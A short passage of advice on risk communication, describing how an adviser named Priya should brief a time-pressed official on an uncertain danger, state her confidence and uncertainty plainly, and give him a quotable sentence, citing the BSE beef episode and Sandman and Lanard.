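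An official who asks whether everything will be all right may have to make a decision within days. He needs to know how likely the danger is, how sure Priya is, what would change her mind, and what each option would cost. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* recommends a short brief with the technical detail in an appendix, because policymakers have little time but want good evidence. A suggested next step can matter more here, because a minister who requires safety tests might reduce the risk far more than 100,000 letters would. Priya should therefore be specific about what she wants him to do and admit which parts are guesswork.

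An adviser whom an official asks for reassurance should assume that he will repeat her words in public. If she tells him there is "no immediate danger", he may announce that there is no danger, as British ministers did about beef during the BSE crisis. She could offer him a sentence that includes the uncertainty and that he can safely read out, which is close to what Sandman and Lanard advise officials to say.
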